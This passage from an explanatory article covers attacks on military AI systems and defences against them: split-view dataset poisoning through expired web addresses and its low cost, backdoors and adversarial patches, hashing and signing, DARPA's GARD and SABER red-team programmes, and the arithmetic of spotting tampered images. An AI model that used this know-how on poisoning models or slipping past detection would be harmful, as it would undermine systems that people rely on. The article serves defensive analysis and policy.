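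A ledger like this would have filled one of the gaps in the Army's command-and-control prototype, which kept no log of what users did. It also makes recovery easier, because a force that discovers a corrupt annotator can withdraw the labels he signed and keep the rest.

Hashes work particularly well against an attack called split-view poisoning. Some public image collections contain web addresses instead of pictures. When the registration of one of these addresses expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture there. The agencies report that buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and only $60 for the COYO-700M collection. If the collection's curator published a hash of each original picture, a developer can discard every download that doesn't match.

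This doesn't work for text and images gathered by a general web crawl, because there is no agreed original to compare them with. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An adversary who runs many websites, as the operators of the Pravda network do, could meet that requirement alone.

A signature also can't show whether the objects in a scene are real. If a crew sets up an inflatable tank as a decoy, the camera's picture of it will still carry a valid signature.

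| Deception | Do hashes and signatures expose it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder edits a stored frame | Yes, because the hash no longer matches |
| A new owner swaps the picture at an old web address | Yes, if the curator published the original's hash |
| An annotator signs a false label | No, but the ledger identifies the annotator |
| A crew displays a decoy or an adversarial patch | No |
| A spoofer shifts the drone's position before the camera signs the frame | No |
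| An enemy signs false images with a captured camera's key | No, until the force cancels the key |

False data can carry a valid signature, so other checks are needed to deal with it, including robust averaging of federated updates, label audits and backdoor detection. The agencies also recommend adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few. However, in experiments that Souly and colleagues published later the same year, adding clean examples barely weakened their attack. Extra clean data may still help against cruder poisoning, such as scattered false labels, but these results give little reason to rely on it against a backdoor.

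### Spare models and scrambled images

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to protect the model itself in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. One was to split the training images among several models, put one into service and keep the rest as spares in case an enemy stole its weights. A spare trained on the same images as the stolen model would probably share its weaknesses.

But splitting the data weakens every model. Under a black-box attack, the models trained on a third of the images scored about 11%. The single model trained on all of them scored 18%, or 8% if the attacker had its weights. If *p* is the probability that the enemy steals the weights, and the force always notices and switches to a spare in time, the two approaches break even when

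8p + 18(1 − p) = 11

which gives a probability of 70%. The spares are worth having only if theft is more likely than that, which agrees with the team's advice to consider them when a white-box attack is highly likely. Even then the gain is almost worthless here, because guessing at random would score 10%.

The other method, shuffling the pixels of every image in a secret order, weakened the attacks but lowered accuracy by 20%. Shuffling destroys some of the local patterns, such as edges and corners, that image models rely on. If the 20% means a fifth of the original 73%, accuracy fell to about 58%.

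Suppose, generously, that shuffling stopped every attack. Without it, the model is right on 73% of clean images and 18% of attacked ones. If a share *a* of all images is under attack, shuffling gives higher overall accuracy only when

73 − 55a < 58

so the enemy would have to be attacking more than about 27% of the images. A surveillance drone films mostly fields and roads that nobody has tampered with, and shuffling would lower its accuracy on all of them. The balance could differ if the few attacked images showed the most important targets. The order of the pixels would also have to remain secret, because an attacker who captured it could include the shuffle in his own calculations.

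The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* warns that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness may make others worse. A force can measure this trade-off on its own model and images before adopting a defence.

### What have GARD and SABER produced?

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to find defences against broad categories of attack, not just known examples. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, this was needed because attacks required less and less knowledge of the target and were getting stronger against the available countermeasures, while researchers lacked a general theory of why models were vulnerable.

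GARD's most visible products are testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes a testbed called Armory, in which researchers run a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, explains that GARD tests its defences in realistic scenarios because common measures of robustness are simplistic and may have little to do with security.

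In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that the agency had handed defensive capabilities from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). The handover made the tools available to the people who buy and manage military AI. It doesn't show how often a protected model would still fail, and DARPA's descriptions of GARD focus more on its aims and tools than on how well it has been measured to protect a fielded system. A testbed of known attacks also needs constant updating, because a newly designed attack can do far better than existing ones, as it did in the US government's test of an AI agent.

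DARPA launched another programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025 to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy and attacks a system with permission. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's internals. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

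The plan covers more of the pipeline than most academic studies do. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work has focused too much on the model. He says attackers could also target the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links. After four months of planning, the red team is to spend nine months running four exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, then do the same with drones.

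The ground vehicles carry cameras and lidar, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. When a prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA will also give the attackers different amounts of information about the system, which would repeat with real vehicles RAND's experiment on how much attackers gain from knowing the system.

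SABER has not yet published answers to these questions. In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop physical, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques for the tests, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the two-year schedule began around then, the ground-vehicle exercises would run into early 2027 and the drone exercises would take up most of the rest of that year. The Pentagon may also keep the most useful results secret, because an adversary would learn from them which attacks work.

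### Ten altered images in a million

Whatever defences it adopts, a force still has to notice when one fails. Suppose it stores a million images, of which an adversary has altered ten. Software that looks for tampering catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alarms

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, checking them all takes about 83 hours. Because almost all the images are unaltered, the reviewer will probably become quicker to dismiss them. The altered images may look ordinary too, because an attacker can make changes that people don't notice. The reviewer therefore needs something to compare each image with, such as a signed original or a radar image of the same place.

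Raising the catch rate to 100% would add half a real alarm and leave the 10,000 false ones. Reducing the false positives would help much more. If every flagged image had to fail a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests made independent mistakes, about nine real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice the tests might share some mistakes, for instance if heavy blur set off both.

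Reviewers can also look for clusters of alarms. Suppose the million images come equally from 1,000 sites, and all ten altered images show the same depot. An ordinary site would produce about ten false alarms, and the depot would produce about 19 alarms in all. If reviewers started with the sites that had 19 or more alarms, they would have perhaps eight sites and 150 flagged images to check, because about seven ordinary sites would reach that number by chance. The depot would fall just short of the cut-off in roughly four cases out of ten. Snow or a faulty camera could also produce a cluster, and an adversary could avoid one by spreading the changes across many sites.

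None of this helps with an image that neither the detector nor the tampering check flags. Random spot checks are a weak answer when altered images are rare. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, a random sample would have to contain about

3 ÷ (10/1,000,000) = 300,000 images

A force could instead drive one of its own trucks past the drone every day and count how often the detector misses it. This takes few resources and would reveal a general decline in performance, but not a backdoor or patch that affects only the enemy's vehicles. To find those, the force would do better to start with the places where radar detects something and the camera doesn't. However, even when the three sensors above are all working normally, at least one disagrees with the others on 63% of real targets.

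Zhang and colleagues recommend that people monitor the software for patterns of failure, and compare this to electronic warfare in the Second World War. Each side repeatedly defeated the other's radio and radar equipment, and the advantage went to the side that more quickly noticed the problem, withdrew the defeated device and issued a new one. A force can deliver a software fix quickly, but Zhang and colleagues expect that training people to work with the changed system will take weeks. A false alarm can therefore also be harmful if it leads a force to withdraw a working detector.

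### Attack or malfunction?

Even a force that notices a failure quickly may not know what caused it. The NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an abrupt change in performance is more likely to come from an attack, and a slow decline from data drift, a natural change in what the system encounters, such as a new season.

The rule may catch an intruder who acts quickly, but it would miss several of the attacks described earlier. A spoofer can shift a drone's reported position by 20 centimetres a second so that it looks like ordinary sensor error. A backdoor leaves average accuracy almost unchanged until the trigger appears. Harmless changes can also be abrupt, such as the first snowfall or a supplier's switch from miles to kilometres in a data field.

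This uncertainty also affects relations between states. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September 2026), written for the British foreign ministry, uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. The report concludes that states could miscalculate and mistrust one another because it is hard to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction and to establish who carried it out. It adds that conventional and nuclear forces may share command and communications systems, so an attack meant for one could hit the other by accident.

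Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is. The underlying mechanism is easy to reproduce with numbers, though. Suppose a detector suddenly stops finding vehicles along one road, a symptom that follows 80% of attacks and 10% of malfunctions. In peacetime, analysts might assume that 2% of serious failures are attacks. The chance that this one is an attack is then

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

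If a crisis leads analysts to assume a 30% chance of attack instead before they see the symptom, the same symptom raises their estimate to 77%. This estimate is higher only because their expectations have changed, so a malfunction in a tense week can look like the opening of a war. A government that expects faults can make the opposite error and dismiss a real attack.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* agrees that complex AI systems make foreign interference hard to distinguish from a failure. But based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios developed with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, it argues that the vulnerabilities military AI brings are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. The consequences do change, because interference could impair NATO's ability to see, decide and act once commanders depend on these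 systems. The report also predicts that escalation will depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not a weapon uses AI.

By contrast, the European Leadership Network argues that AI-enabled systems are vulnerable to cyberattack in ways that traditional military platforms are not. The two organisations disagree partly about what counts as a kind of vulnerability. The Atlantic Council is largely right about the routes of attack, since espionage, hacking, jamming and corrupt insiders all predate machine learning. Its claim fits less well with attacks on what a model has learned. A crew that paints a pattern on a truck to fool a model doesn't break into any system, so careful password management and software patching won't stop it. A poisoned model may contain no malicious code for a virus scanner to find.

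Both policy studies recommend fallbacks. RAND calls for recovery plans and fallback options, reviews after serious incidents, and agreed channels for contacting an adversary. The Atlantic Council wants NATO to maintain secondary systems for transmitting information and to rehearse their use. Fallbacks are valuable partly because a unit can switch to them before anyone identifies the cause of a problem. The unit can return to human analysts and voice radio within minutes, while investigators take weeks to decide whether anyone attacked the detector. The government can delay any retaliation until they have decided. But the analysts have to be good enough to take over, and the Atlantic Council warns that people may lose skills as they delegate more tasks to machines.
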